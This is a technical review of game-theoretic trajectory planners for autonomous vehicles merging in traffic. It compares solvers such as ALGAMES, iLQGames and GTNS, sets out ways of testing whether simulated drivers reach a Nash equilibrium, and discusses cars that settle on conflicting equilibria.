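*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of highway game in which drivers who switch to better plans one at a time never return to an earlier set of plans. Each driver's cost depends only on that driver's own speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes, and vehicles affect each other only through safety rules. When one driver switches to a lower-cost plan, nobody else's cost changes, so the total cost falls. Returning to an earlier set of plans would require the total to rise again. The argument no longer holds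 in this form if a driver's cost also depends on how close other vehicles are, because one driver's improvement can then raise another's cost.

Käfer and colleagues' planner also chooses lanes within each best response. Given the other vehicles' current trajectories, it maps the collision-free stretches of each lane at each time step, links the stretches a vehicle could drive between, and searches for the best path through them. One best response can therefore switch from one gap to another, a change that a solver making only small adjustments would miss. They solve a simplified version of the path problem to save time, and they prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium only under stated conditions.

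*Robust Optimal Lane-changing Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2024) proves that the process ends after finitely many rounds in a lane change involving an automated and a human-driven vehicle. The proof assumes that a vehicle that finishes farther ahead than in the previous round is also farther ahead at every earlier moment.

The main practical drawback of iterated best response is that it is slow, since every best response is a separate trajectory-planning problem. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) avoids much of the work by fixing a set of candidate trajectories, calculating all collisions and distances once, and then updating only the candidates' probabilities. It needed 1.33 rounds on average when the vehicle was stationary in traffic and 2.22 for left turns. In a test by Le Cleac'h and colleagues with full trajectory planning, ALGAMES was 4 to 10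 times faster than iterated best response.

### iLQGames: solving a simpler game over and over

Game theorists have long known how to solve games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A merge is approximately such a game if every vehicle stays close to a given trajectory, and iLQGames uses this approximation.

1. Start with a strategy for each driver and simulate the trajectories that result.
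2. Approximate the dynamics around those trajectories by linear equations, and each driver's cost by a quadratic function.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly. The solution is a feedback rule for each driver, made up of a planned input, a correction for any departure from the planned state, and an adjustment to the plan itself.
4. Apply only a small part of the adjustment, often about 1%, because the approximation is unreliable far from the current trajectories.
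5. Simulate again and repeat until the trajectories stop changing.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the method on three people swapping places in a narrow hallway, starting from 500 random sets of strategies. Six runs failed to converge, and the researchers replaced them with new samples. Five converged to odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other, although they were supposed to stay a metre apart. The rest fell into three groups, and in each group one or more people gave way to let the others pass.

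Even a run that converges may not have found a local equilibrium of the original game. The final strategies are an exact equilibrium of the simplified game, but the simplification leaves out some of the ways one player's inputs affect another's cost. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say their solutions resemble local Nash equilibria, with subtle differences.

### ALGAMES: Newton steps and a price on collisions

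ALGAMES works on all the drivers' problems at once. At a best response, no small change to a driver's own plan can lower that driver's cost, so the slope of the cost is zero in every direction the plan can change. ALGAMES combines these zero-slope conditions for every driver with the vehicle dynamics in one system of equations, G(y) = 0, where y contains the states, the inputs and auxiliary variables called multipliers.

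It solves the system with Newton's method, starting from a guess in which no car steers, brakes or accelerates. At each guess, the solver calculates G and the matrix H of its derivatives, then takes the step −H⁻¹G, which would reach the solution exactly if G were linear. If the full step does not shrink G enough, the solver takes a shorter one.

An outer loop deals with collisions. Each constraint has a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on violating it, and a penalty weight ρ. If c is the size of the violation, a driver pays an extra λc + ρc²/2. After each round of Newton steps, ALGAMES raises λ by ρc and multiplies ρ by 10. In the 10-metre example, c is the shortfall 10 − a − b. Setting each driver's slope to zero gives a = λ + ρc and b = λ + ρc. With the starting values that Le Cleac'h and colleagues use, λ = 0 and ρ = 1, the rounds go like this:

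| Round | λ | ρ | Metres added by each driver | Shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 10 | 4.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 100 | 4.9996 | 0.0008 |

ALGAMES arrives at a split of 5 and 5, rather than any other, because both drivers face the same λ. Le Cleac'h and colleagues call this a notion of fairness, but the split depends on how the designer scales each driver's costs. Doubling the target-lane driver's cost from b²/2 to b² would not change that driver's preferences, but the merging driver would then add 6.67 metres and the target-lane driver 3.33.

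### The 2021 ramp-merge tests

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested the reliability of their solver, ALGAMES, on a merge with two cars on the road and one on the ramp. They ran it 1,000 times, varying the cars' starting positions by up to a metre, their speeds by up to 3% and their headings by up to 2.5 degrees. ALGAMES failed to converge in five runs and iLQGames failed in three, but iLQGames took 350 milliseconds on average, against 110 for ALGAMES. In a separate timing test with four cars, iLQGames was faster, at 705 milliseconds against 860.

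The starting positions were all small variations on one scene, so the 99.5% measures reliability in that scene, not across ramp merges in general. The failures typically began with a poor first guess. If the guess has every car coasting, a faster car can drive through a slower one ahead, and the solver may then get stuck with overlapping trajectories. Zhu and Borrelli later compared ALGAMES with their own solver in simulated car racing. ALGAMES did as well on nearly straight track, which is closer to a freeway merge than curved track is, but it failed more often on curves and with longer plans. The new solver's success rate was up to 32% higher.

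In a second test, Le Cleac'h and colleagues measured the outcome of their crowded-highway merge from 100 varied starting positions. With ALGAMES replanning throughout, the ramp car merged between two of the three highway cars, in second or third place, in 96% of the runs. The predict-then-plan baseline froze in 85%. It assumed that every other car would keep its speed and direction, which is about the simplest prediction possible, so the baseline might freeze less often with a better predictor. ALGAMES had a good estimate of the other drivers' cost functions because the experimenters had written them.

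### What convergence proves

When ALGAMES converges, the slope of each driver's cost is close to zero. The slope is zero at a local minimum, but it can also be zero at a local maximum or at a saddle point, which is lowest in some directions and highest in others. For example, a plan might put the merging vehicle exactly level with the target-lane vehicle, with only a smooth proximity cost keeping them apart. The proximity cost peaks there, so its slope is zero and the plan meets the first-order conditions, even though moving forward or back would lower the cost.

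Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, add a check that each driver's cost curves upwards in every direction the active constraints allow. For each driver, the solver counts the positive and negative eigenvalues of a matrix built from the driver's costs and constraints. The number of positive eigenvalues must equal the number of variables in the driver's plan, the number of negative ones must equal the number of active constraints, and none may be zero. A solution that passes for every driver is a local equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026) uses the same count and states that Newton methods are prone to ending at saddle points and maxima.

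Zhang and Tsiotras also use the test while the solver runs. If a driver's matrix fails, they add just enough artificial curvature to make it pass before taking the next step, which tends to push the solver away from saddle points. They tried this on highway merges where two to eight cars all wanted the left lane, with 100 random starting arrangements for each number of cars. Without the correction, solutions often failed the test, especially with more cars. With the correction and up to ten fresh starting guesses, every solution passed for two to seven cars, and 98% passed for eight. The solver was also faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames for every number of cars.

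The 2021 ALGAMES runs had no curvature test, so some of the 995 that converged may have ended at saddle points. Even in a solution that passes the test, a driver could still do better by making a large change, such as moving to a different gap in traffic. A solver's convergence rate therefore doesn't measure the best-response gap, which is how much a driver could gain by changing only its own trajectory.

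### Searching for global equilibria: GTNS

Engle and colleagues try to find global equilibria with Game-Theoretic Nested Search (GTNS). It replaces the continuous range of trajectories with a graph for each car. Each point in the graph is a combination of position, heading, speed and steering angle, and each link is a one-second movement the car can physically make. A trajectory is a path along these links, so the planner can consider very different manoeuvres without starting from a guess.

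The outer search builds a joint plan for all the cars, one second at a time. It always extends the most promising partial plan, judged by a global cost that the designer chooses, such as a weighted sum of the cars' costs. An inner search then tests each partial plan that the outer search selects. For each car in turn, it holds the other cars' paths fixed and looks for a lower-cost path for that car. If it finds one, GTNS discards the partial plan and all plans that extend it. The first plan to reach the goal and pass the test has the lowest global cost of all the plans that pass.

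On a two-lane road with two cars, GTNS took between 0.03 and 4.6 seconds on a laptop, depending on the distance to the goal. Three cars took 10.7 seconds at the shortest distance. On an open map without obstacles, a three-car problem took 3.7 seconds at one distance and 396 seconds at another. These times exclude building the graphs, which took several hours for an overtaking scenario, although a designer can build them in advance and reuse them. GTNS is too slow to replan many times a second as ALGAMES does. Engle and colleagues intend it for plans that the cars compute once and then carry out.

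The inner search compares a car's path only with other paths that reach exactly the same final state in the same number of steps. Engle and colleagues' definition of equilibrium allows a car to deviate to any path with the same number of steps, wherever it ends. In a merge, the search's narrower test leaves out the most important deviation. If a plan has the merging car brake and enter behind the target-lane car, the search never considers entering ahead, even if that would be much better for the merging car, because the car would end in a different state.

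GTNS needs this restriction to discard partial plans safely. Engle and colleagues prove that if a full plan passes the test, its opening seconds pass too. If a car had a better way to reach the same intermediate state, it could take that and then continue as before, which would improve the full plan too. If the alternative opening could end in a different state, a driver who brakes now to avoid trouble later could look irrational for the first two seconds, and the search would discard a good plan.

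A plan that passes is therefore an equilibrium among routes to a given final state. Who goes first depends on the global objective.

The costs weaken the test further. Engle and colleagues define a car's cost as the number of steps plus the proximity penalty. Paths with the same number of steps can differ only in the penalty, which was zero in the intersection and racetrack examples. With this cost, the test could not reject any collision-free plan in those examples. The results did change with the priority given to each car, so the software may count costs differently, but the priorities are part of the global objective, not the equilibrium test.

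### A planner for lane closures

Another way to avoid dependence on a starting guess is to sample a limited number of trajectories and return to a payoff table. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) does this for vehicles that must leave a closed lane. Its planner pairs each merging vehicle with the nearest vehicle behind it in the target lane. It samples six-second trajectories for both vehicles, covering manoeuvres such as proceeding, waiting and merging. It then fills in a table with the payoffs for every pair of trajectories and solves it for a Nash equilibrium. The vehicles follow the result for two seconds, and the planner then replans from their new positions.

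Payoffs run from 0 to 10, with 50% of the weight on safety, 30% on avoiding sudden braking and 20% on progress. A collision sets the safety part to zero but doesn't change the others, so a trajectory that ends in a crash could still score up to 5. The generalized games that ALGAMES solves would exclude such a trajectory.

Nour and colleagues tested the planner in a traffic simulation of a Dublin motorway with one lane closed for a kilometre, using ten random seeds. They compared it with the simulator's standard lane-changing rules for two types of vehicle.

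| Measure | Partly automated, standard rules | Partly automated, game-based planner | Fully automated, standard rules | Fully automated, game-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral conflicts per minute | 525.5 | 342.9 | 288.4 | 286.1 |
| Share of time-to-collision values under 2 seconds | 28.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

For the partly automated vehicles, conflicts fell by about 35%, and both improvements were statistically significant. Neither difference was significant for the fully automated vehicles. Nour and colleagues say this is because those vehicles already kept safe gaps under the standard rules, which left little to improve.

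The planner calculated both vehicles' trajectories from the same table, so the simulation did not test what happens when the target-lane driver departs from the planned trajectory. Nour and colleagues also do not report how often the vehicles' behaviour met an equilibrium condition. The fall in conflicts is evidence that the planner made merging safer for one type of simulated vehicle, but the fall could be due to the payoffs or the frequent replanning as much as to solving for an equilibrium.

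## How simulations test whether an equilibrium was reached

A simulator records positions, speeds and crashes, but whether the drivers reached a Nash equilibrium depends on whether any of them would have gained by driving differently. Researchers test for this in several ways, and the same two vehicles can pass one test and fail another. The two-action merge is useful for checking these tests because its equilibria are easy to calculate. In its payoff table, a driver gets 3 for going first, 1 for going second, 0 if both give way and −10 in a conflict.

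### Matching the outcome to a listed equilibrium

The simplest test is to list the game's equilibria, run the simulation and count how often the vehicles end up in one of them. For the payoff table, a researcher would count the encounters in which one vehicle proceeded and the other gave way.

This count misleads when drivers choose at random. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver proceeds with probability 3/14, so only 34% of encounters match a pure equilibrium. If each driver instead proceeds with probability 1/2, 50% match, but the drivers are not at an equilibrium, because each gets −1.5 on average and would get 0.5 by always giving way. To recognise the mixed equilibrium, a researcher has to compare the frequencies of all four outcomes with the predicted ones over many encounters.

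An outcome can also match an equilibrium when neither driver responded to the other. If a target-lane vehicle is programmed to yield to everyone, the outcome will be go/yield whenever the merging vehicle goes. The target-lane vehicle would yield even if the gap were wide enough for both to proceed comfortably, when keeping its speed would give it a higher payoff. Running the same vehicles through situations with different equilibria shows whether a vehicle is following a fixed rule like this.

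### The best-response gap

A stricter test calculates the best-response gap for each driver:

gapₘ(m, t) = (highest value of uₘ(m′, t) over all m′) − uₘ(m, t)

gapₜ(m, t) = (highest value of uₜ(m, t′) over all t′) − uₜ(m, t)

For the payoff table, the gaps are as follows.

| Strategies | Gap for each driver | Average payoff for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| One proceeds, the other gives way | 0 | 3 and 1 |
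| Both give way | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 |
| Both proceed (conflict) | 1 − (−10) = 11 | −10 |
| Each tosses a coin | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 | −1.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0 | 0.21 |

The mixed equilibrium passes the test, although about two in three encounters end in a conflict or with both drivers giving way. The gap compares the average payoffs of whole strategies, so it does not include a driver's regret after one unlucky encounter. A researcher who calculated the gap separately for each encounter, from the actions the drivers happened to take, would get an average of about 2.4 and wrongly conclude that the drivers were far from equilibrium.

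A simulated vehicle can almost always gain at least a little by changing its strategy alone, so researchers allow a tolerance, usually written ε. *α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024), a study of automated car racing, defines a set of strategies as an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Game theorists also call the amount players can gain by deviating "exploitability", which *ApproxED* (2023) describes as the main measure of closeness to equilibrium.

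To interpret a reported gap, a reader has to know how the study combines the drivers' gaps. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) adds the two gaps, which would give 6 when both drivers give way and 22 in a conflict. It also assigns an infinite gap to any pair of plans that breaks a shared safety constraint. In the example of a space 10 metres too short, suppose the merging driver adds 5 metres. If the target-lane driver adds 5.01 metres, the summed gap is about 0.1, but if that driver adds 4.99, it is infinite. A simulation with small numerical errors therefore needs a tolerance for the constraint as well.

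Other studies report the gap as a share of the driver's cost. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, divide the saving from the best deviation by the cost of the original plan. This makes drivers with different cost scales comparable, but the percentage depends on what else the cost includes. Adding 100 to every payoff in the table would leave every best response unchanged, but the gap of 3 when both give way would become 3% of a payoff of 100 and fall within a 5% tolerance.

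### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Finding a driver's best response takes one comparison if there are only two actions, but with whole trajectories or policies, a program has to search for it and may miss it. The gain the search finds is therefore a lower bound on the gain from switching to the true best response. A large measured gain proves that the strategies are not an equilibrium, but a gain of zero doesn't prove that they are.

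Khakpour and colleagues fix the inputs of all the other vehicles and re-optimise one vehicle's inputs, starting from the solution itself and from two altered versions of it. In games where their solver converged, these searches found no way for 93–94% of players to cut their cost by more than 1%. All three searches start near the solution, so they could easily miss a plan that changes who goes first, and the researchers call their solutions approximate *local* equilibria. Their solver computes rules that react to other vehicles, but the other vehicles do not react during this check. It therefore tests whether a vehicle would depart from its planned inputs, which is a different condition from a feedback equilibrium.

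Naidja and colleagues estimate the gap by drawing a random sample of alternative strategies for each driver and taking the largest gain from switching to one of them. They show that this estimate always lies between zero and the true gap. Their solver then looks for the pair of strategies with the smallest estimate. In tests on an intersection with between 50 and 160 strategies per driver, the estimate reached 0.0000. Because the solver minimises the same estimate that it outputs, it may favour a pair whose best alternative the sample missed. Checking the final pair against a fresh, larger sample would be a stricter test.

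Restricting the alternatives has a similar effect. In Kalaria and colleagues' racing game, a policy consists of five numbers that control how closely a car follows the racing line and how it overtakes and blocks. A car can deviate only by changing these numbers, so even at an equilibrium of this game, it might do better with a manoeuvre that no choice of the numbers can produce.

For a learned policy, the usual search method is to train an exploiter, a new policy that replaces one vehicle's policy and learns to maximize its payoff while the other vehicles' policies stay fixed. The estimated gap is the exploiter's average payoff minus the original policy's. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed this approach in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) for games too large for an exact calculation, which requires working through every possible course of play. Their estimate converged to the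 exact value in small games, and in large games the method learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that masters board games by playing against itself.

An exploiter can fail to find a better policy because its network is too small or its training too short. In a merge, an exploiter that tries to enter ahead will crash often at first. It may learn to wait and never try accelerating earlier, which would have let it merge safely. The measured gap would then be zero even if the true gap were large.

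In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters trained against Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the exploiters were small networks, and a better one might have earned more. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player board game, shows that the choice of exploiter can also affect comparisons between agents. Agents from two training methods looked less exploitable than an imitation-trained agent against one set of exploiters, but the difference was less clear against the strongest exploiters.

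The lower bound applies to the exploiter's true average payoff, which a short test can overstate. Suppose the penalty for a conflict is 100 instead of 10. At the mixed equilibrium, the target-lane driver then keeps speed in only about 3% of encounters, and a merging driver who always goes gains nothing on average. But in 20 test drives, the merging driver has a 56% chance of meeting no conflict. Going would then appear to have a payoff of 3 each time, and the measured gap would be about 3 although the true gap is zero.

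### Solver residuals

A residual measures how far a solver's equations are from holding exactly, or how much its answer changes between iterations. Khakpour and colleagues' solver stops when, for three iterations in a row, no vehicle's state changes by more than 0.01 and the total cost changes by less than one part in a million. This shows that the solver has converged, and they test separately whether it converged to an equilibrium.

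Khakpour and colleagues found that solver convergence and best-response gaps can rank planners differently. They compared the game with an independent planner, in which each vehicle optimises against a fixed forecast of the others. When the planners knew each vehicle's route but not its end point, the independent planner converged for 88 of 96 vehicles and the game for 79. However, the independent planner's convergence shows only that it solved its own problem, which differs from the game. Only 58–60% of players using the independent planner had best-response gaps within 1%, against 86–89% for the game, including runs that had not converged.

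Runs that do not converge can also end close to an equilibrium. The figures for the game imply that around half or more of the players in these runs passed the 1% test. A convergence rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of players at an approximate equilibrium.

### Training curves that level off

Researchers who train policies often stop when a performance curve flattens and treat the result as an equilibrium. Zanardi and colleagues look for a stable social cost. Yan and Liu plot a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a driver's total reward when only that driver changes policy. After the curve flattened, they called their policies Nash equilibrium policies without measuring how much any one driver could still gain by changing policy alone. They cite a proof that gradient training reaches an equilibrium in games with a potential function, but the proof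 covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. Yan and Liu instead train one neural network shared by nine vehicles.

With the payoffs in the table, training can level off at a policy that is not an equilibrium. Suppose both vehicles use one policy that proceeds with probability p and cannot tell which vehicle is which, and training adjusts p to maximise their total payoff. Each driver's average payoff is 4p − 14p², which peaks at p = 1/7. Training levels off there, with a payoff of 0.29 per driver, although either driver alone could gain a further 0.86 by always proceeding. Training the same policy on the game's potential function would instead lead to p = 3/14, the mixed equilibrium. Whether a flat training curve indicates an equilibrium therefore depends on which quantity the training maximised.

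### Agreement between the cars' plans

If each car runs its own planner, a researcher can compare the trajectory one car forecasts for the other with the trajectory the other car plans. A close match means the cars expect the same order of passage, but that order may not be an equilibrium. For example, two planners with the same overcautious rule could agree that both cars will give way, and each driver would have a gap of 3.

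If the cars follow different equilibria and both proceed, each plan is still a best response to that car's own forecast, so each planner calculates a best-response gap of zero. The gap for what the cars actually do is 11 each. The test therefore has to calculate the gap from the strategies that both vehicles follow, not from one planner's forecast.

### Collision and merge-success rates

Many studies measure driving outcomes such as collisions or completed merges. Lin and Tian, for example, list higher merge success among the benefits of game-based trajectory planning. These outcomes are weak evidence of whether drivers reached an equilibrium. Two drivers who always give way never collide, but each has a gap of 3. Drivers at the mixed equilibrium conflict in 4.6% of encounters, even though their gap is zero.

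Yan and Liu compared their jointly trained policy with one trained alone among vehicles that followed a fixed car-following rule. In 500 test merges, neither policy had a collision when the surrounding vehicles used the jointly trained policies or the fixed rule. When the surrounding vehicles held a constant speed, the two policies averaged 15.4 and 15.6 collisions. Collision rate therefore barely distinguishes a policy trained for equilibrium from one that was not.

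Collisions can also result from the payoffs. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in each pair so that both would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. Both vehicles then followed the game's solution, which the solver updated every half second. They collided in 43% of the 93 scenarios. Penalizing predicted conflicts ten times as heavily cut this to 12%. The remaining collisions happened because the penalty for contact had an upper limit, which made it smaller than the penalty for braking. With a much stiffer penalty and smoother steering, collisions fell to zero. On the recorded interactions, however, more runs reached the iteration limit without converging under the stiffer penalty.

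### How the design of a test changes the attainment rate

An attainment rate is the share of tests that meet a stated equilibrium condition, and it can change with the test's design even when the driving stays the same. Suppose a simulation produces 100 encounters with the original payoffs. The merging vehicle goes and the other yields in 50, the merging vehicle waits and the other keeps its speed in 30, both give way in 18, and both proceed in 2. Each driver chooses an action with certainty, so the researcher can score each encounter by the actions taken. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the test at a time.

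| Test design | Attainment rate |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs, no tolerance | 80% |
| Tolerance of 3 | 98% |
| Payoffs that give each driver 2 if both proceed | 2% |
| 100 extra encounters with wide gaps, which the drivers handle correctly | 90% |
| A target-lane vehicle that always keeps its speed, with the merging vehicle's choices unchanged | 48% |

A tolerance somewhat stricter than 1% would have changed little in Khakpour and colleagues' converged games, where the median gap was below one millionth of a player's cost and 90% of gaps were below 0.6%. Their rate is the share of players who pass, but an encounter is at equilibrium only if every player passes. If 93% of players pass and failures are independent, all three players pass in about 80% of three-vehicle encounters.

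The starting states determine how often drivers compete for space. In Khakpour and colleagues' recordings, crossing vehicles stayed far apart, so they had to construct the tight conflicts themselves. Averaging over starting states can hide failures. An average equilibrium gap of 0.3 could mean a gap of 3 in one of every ten encounters and none in the rest, and those may be the only ones where drivers competed for space. Yan and Liu define equilibrium by a driver's average reward over all starting states, while Kalaria and colleagues require the equilibrium condition to hold from every state.

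An equilibrium is a property of a particular set of strategies, so changing the opponents changes what the test measures. A policy can be a best response to the partners it trained with and do badly against others. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) found that policies trained against copies of themselves relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore adds two tests. One puts the policy among vehicles that replay recorded human trajectories and don't react to it. The other pairs policies from separate training runs to check whether good results depend on conventions specific to one run. Both tests measure how well a policy copes with unfamiliar drivers, but neither measures its best-response gap against them.

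## When two cars compute different equilibria

Two cars running the same planner with the same payoffs can still choose conflicting actions, because a merge often has two equilibria and each car may follow a different one. This is called an equilibrium mismatch.

Suppose the merging vehicle's planner computes wait/keep and the target-lane vehicle's planner computes go/yield. The merging vehicle hangs back to let the other pass, and the target-lane vehicle slows down to let it in. With the payoffs used so far, each planner predicts a payoff of 1 for going second, but both vehicles get 0. If the equilibria are swapped, both vehicles proceed, and each gets −10 instead of the predicted 3.

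Two cars can compute different equilibria if their solvers start from different guesses. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* adds that the equilibrium also depends on the game's parameters, so two cars that weigh speed against comfort differently might settle on different passing orders.

### Replanning after a bad first guess

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested how long such disagreements last. They simulated a ramp merge between two cars, each running its own copy of ALGAMES. Each copy planned its own car's trajectory, predicted the other's, and kept replanning as the cars moved. The researchers gave the two copies very different first guesses and repeated the merge from 100 random starting states.

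In about a third of the runs, the cars began with significantly different predictions of what would happen. Replanning quickly cut this to 2 runs in 100. In one example, the ramp car planned to merge after the other car, while the other car planned to let the ramp car go first. Within 0.2 seconds, both planned for the ramp car to go first.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that one of the equilibria can become infeasible as the cars move, because it would need more braking, acceleration or steering than the planner allows, or would take a car off the road. For example, suppose the merging car is 4 metres ahead of the other and their centres must be 10 metres apart. To merge in front, the merging car must gain 6 metres on the other, and to merge behind, it must lose 14. With 3 seconds left, the cars' accelerations must differ by about 1.3 m/s² to merge in front and 3.1 m/s² to merge behind.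 If both cars brake equally for a second, each to let the other go, their relative position stays the same, but the required differences rise to 3 and 7 m/s². If the cars can manage a difference of at most 6 m/s², merging behind is no longer possible, and both planners can find only the passing order in which the merging car goes first.

In the runs that stayed mismatched, each car's solution usually changed little, probably because the solver tends to stay close to its previous plan, which can preserve a disagreement. The 2 in 100 figure counts runs in which the cars' plans still differed, not collisions. The initial third depends on how different the researchers made the first guesses, so it does not estimate how often two cars on a road would disagree.

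### Cars that keep choosing their own favourite

Engle and colleagues found far worse results with GTNS, their search method for global equilibria. They first had the cars follow plans from different equilibria without replanning, and most cases ended in a collision. To address the objection that such plans are bound to be brittle, they ran a second version in which each car replanned at every step using the other cars' latest positions. Each car used its own cost as the global objective, so it always chose the equilibrium with the lowest cost for itself.

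Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision, including the three-car highway merge and an overtake into the path of oncoming traffic. The exceptions were simple encounters, such as two cars on a racetrack that started far apart. Engle and colleagues do not say how many scenarios they ran or how many ended in a collision, so their result cannot be compared with ALGAMES's rate of 2 in 100.

The main difference between the tests is probably where the disagreement came from. In the ALGAMES test, it came from the cars' first guesses, and later planning did not renew it. In the GTNS test, each car's selection rule renewed the disagreement at every step. As long as either car could still go first, each planner could choose an equilibrium in which the other car gave way.

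The timing also differed. Each move in GTNS lasts one second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 metres before it can change its plan, whereas ALGAMES replans many times a second. Cars that both yield also slow down, which leaves them more time to settle who goes first than if both proceed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Faster replanning might have prevented some of the GTNS collisions by letting a car detect sooner that it could no longer go first, but until then the car would only have repeated the same selfish choice more often.

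Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria may also explain some crashes between human drivers. They cite reports that failing to judge another driver's path or speed contributes to at least 13% of accidents in the US and 11% of fatal accidents in the UK. The link to equilibria is conjecture, since a driver can misjudge another car's speed without having any equilibrium in mind.

### Why replanning cannot break a perfect tie

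Replanning resolves the disagreement only if something eventually favours one passing order. In the symmetric intersection test by Kataria and colleagues, the two scale-model cars stayed stopped even though their Nash controllers recalculated 100 times a second. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) studies a similar choice between equilibria for two vehicles in a tight space and links it to recent news reports of deadlocked autonomous vehicles.

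The way the controllers break ties may explain the halt. Each controller tries every combination of the two cars' accelerations, held constant for 1.5 seconds, and adds up the costs. It keeps the first combination with the lowest total. When the cars approach symmetrically, "this car brakes, the other goes" has the same total as "this car goes, the other brakes", so the controller keeps whichever it tries first.

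Each controller goes through its own car's accelerations in the outer loop. If the list starts with the hardest braking, each controller first reaches a combination in which its own car brakes, and both cars stop. If it starts with the hardest acceleration, both cars go. Kataria and colleagues do not give the order of the list. Alternatively, both cars braking may have had the lowest total over such a short horizon.

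A small asymmetry was enough to settle which car went first. In the scale-model test, one car started 1.2 metres from the intersection and the other 1.0 metre away. In simulation, one car started at 0.4 m/s and the other at rest. Random starting states like those in the ALGAMES test almost never produce an exact tie, which may partly explain why replanning did so well there.

### Choosing the equilibrium with the lowest total cost

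One remedy is to have every car choose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. The lane-merging planner by Zhang and colleagues, which follows this rule, lists the merging vehicle's options, such as which gap to aim for and when to change lanes, and treats the surrounding traffic as a second player that can yield or assert itself. It simulates each combination for five seconds, fills in a cost table and finds the pure Nash equilibria. If there are several, it picks the one with the lowest sum of both players' costs.

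Two cars will agree under this rule only if both use it, both assign the same payoffs, and there is no tie. In the two-action merge, the payoffs add up to 4 at both go/yield and wait/keep, so the rule cannot choose between them. If the ramp is running out and waiting is worth one point less to the merging driver, go/yield still totals 4 but wait/keep totals 3, so the merging car goes first. The target-lane driver then gets 1 instead of 3, and might prefer a different rule.

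Zhang and colleagues' planner also multiplies the surrounding traffic's cost for each action by one minus the estimated probability of that action. If the planner estimates an 80% chance that the other driver will yield, it counts only 20% of the cost of yielding and 80% of the cost of asserting. This lowers the cost of the likelier action relative to the other, so the planner is more likely to choose an equilibrium that includes it. The adjustment may help a car among human drivers, but two cars running this planner would each adjust the other's costs and could pick different equilibria.

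Engle and colleagues' global objective is a more general version of the same remedy. At a simulated four-way intersection, the first car went first when the priority weight was 0.5 or more, and the second car went first when the weight was lower. Every car would have to use the same weight, which Engle and colleagues suggest an outside authority could set.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each driver. In the two-action merge, the mediator could toss a coin between go/yield and wait/keep. Each driver would get 2 on average, compared with 0.21 at the mixed equilibrium, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation. But both drivers would need a way to receive it. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) considers when a team should communicate to rule out equilibria that are bad for the team.

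### The Stackelberg fallback

When a cost table has no pure Nash equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues' planner uses a Stackelberg solution in which its own car is the follower. The other driver does not need to know anything about the planner but must take the lead. If both cars fall back on the follower's role, each waits for the other, as Kataria and colleagues' two followers did.

Making both cars leaders is more dangerous. The scale-model cars collided when both were leaders, although in simulation one of them gave way. Kataria and colleagues treat the simulated run as safe and blame the difference on sensing errors in the real cars. But the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, far less than the width of a one-tenth-scale car, so by that measure they would have collided too.

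### Agreed priority rules

A priority rule settles the order before the cars meet. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) gives an example with two miniature race cars, one slightly ahead of the other. The table lists the lead car's payoff first. Each payoff is a car's progress along the track in metres, or −1 for a collision.

| | Trailing car goes left | Trailing car goes straight |
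|---|---|---|
| **Lead car goes left** | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| **Lead car goes straight** | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

In each of the game's two pure equilibria, one car goes straight and the other goes left. If each car assumes the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and collide. The payoffs add up to 1.69 at both equilibria, so the cars can't use the total to choose between them. Having each car respond to the other's last choice would not help either, because Liniger and Lygeros note that the cars would then cycle between both going straight and both going left.

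Their solution is a "rule of the road" that selects the equilibrium preferred by the car that starts ahead. They prove that this has the same result as a Stackelberg game led by that car, provided the trailing car can still avoid a collision after the lead car takes its best path. The lead car can then choose its path without considering the other, and the trailing car plans around it. The proof assumes that the cars affect each other only through collisions, so it would not cover a merge in which drivers are also penalized for being close.

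The other driver must know the rule, accept it, and agree on who is ahead. On a racetrack it is usually clear who is ahead, but a merging vehicle and a target-lane vehicle may be almost level, and each measures the distance with its own sensors. Kataria and colleagues warn that small sensing errors can change the equilibrium a controller selects. Always giving the target lane priority would make the measurement unnecessary, but a merging vehicle could then get stuck on the ramp in dense traffic.

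### Planning for both answers

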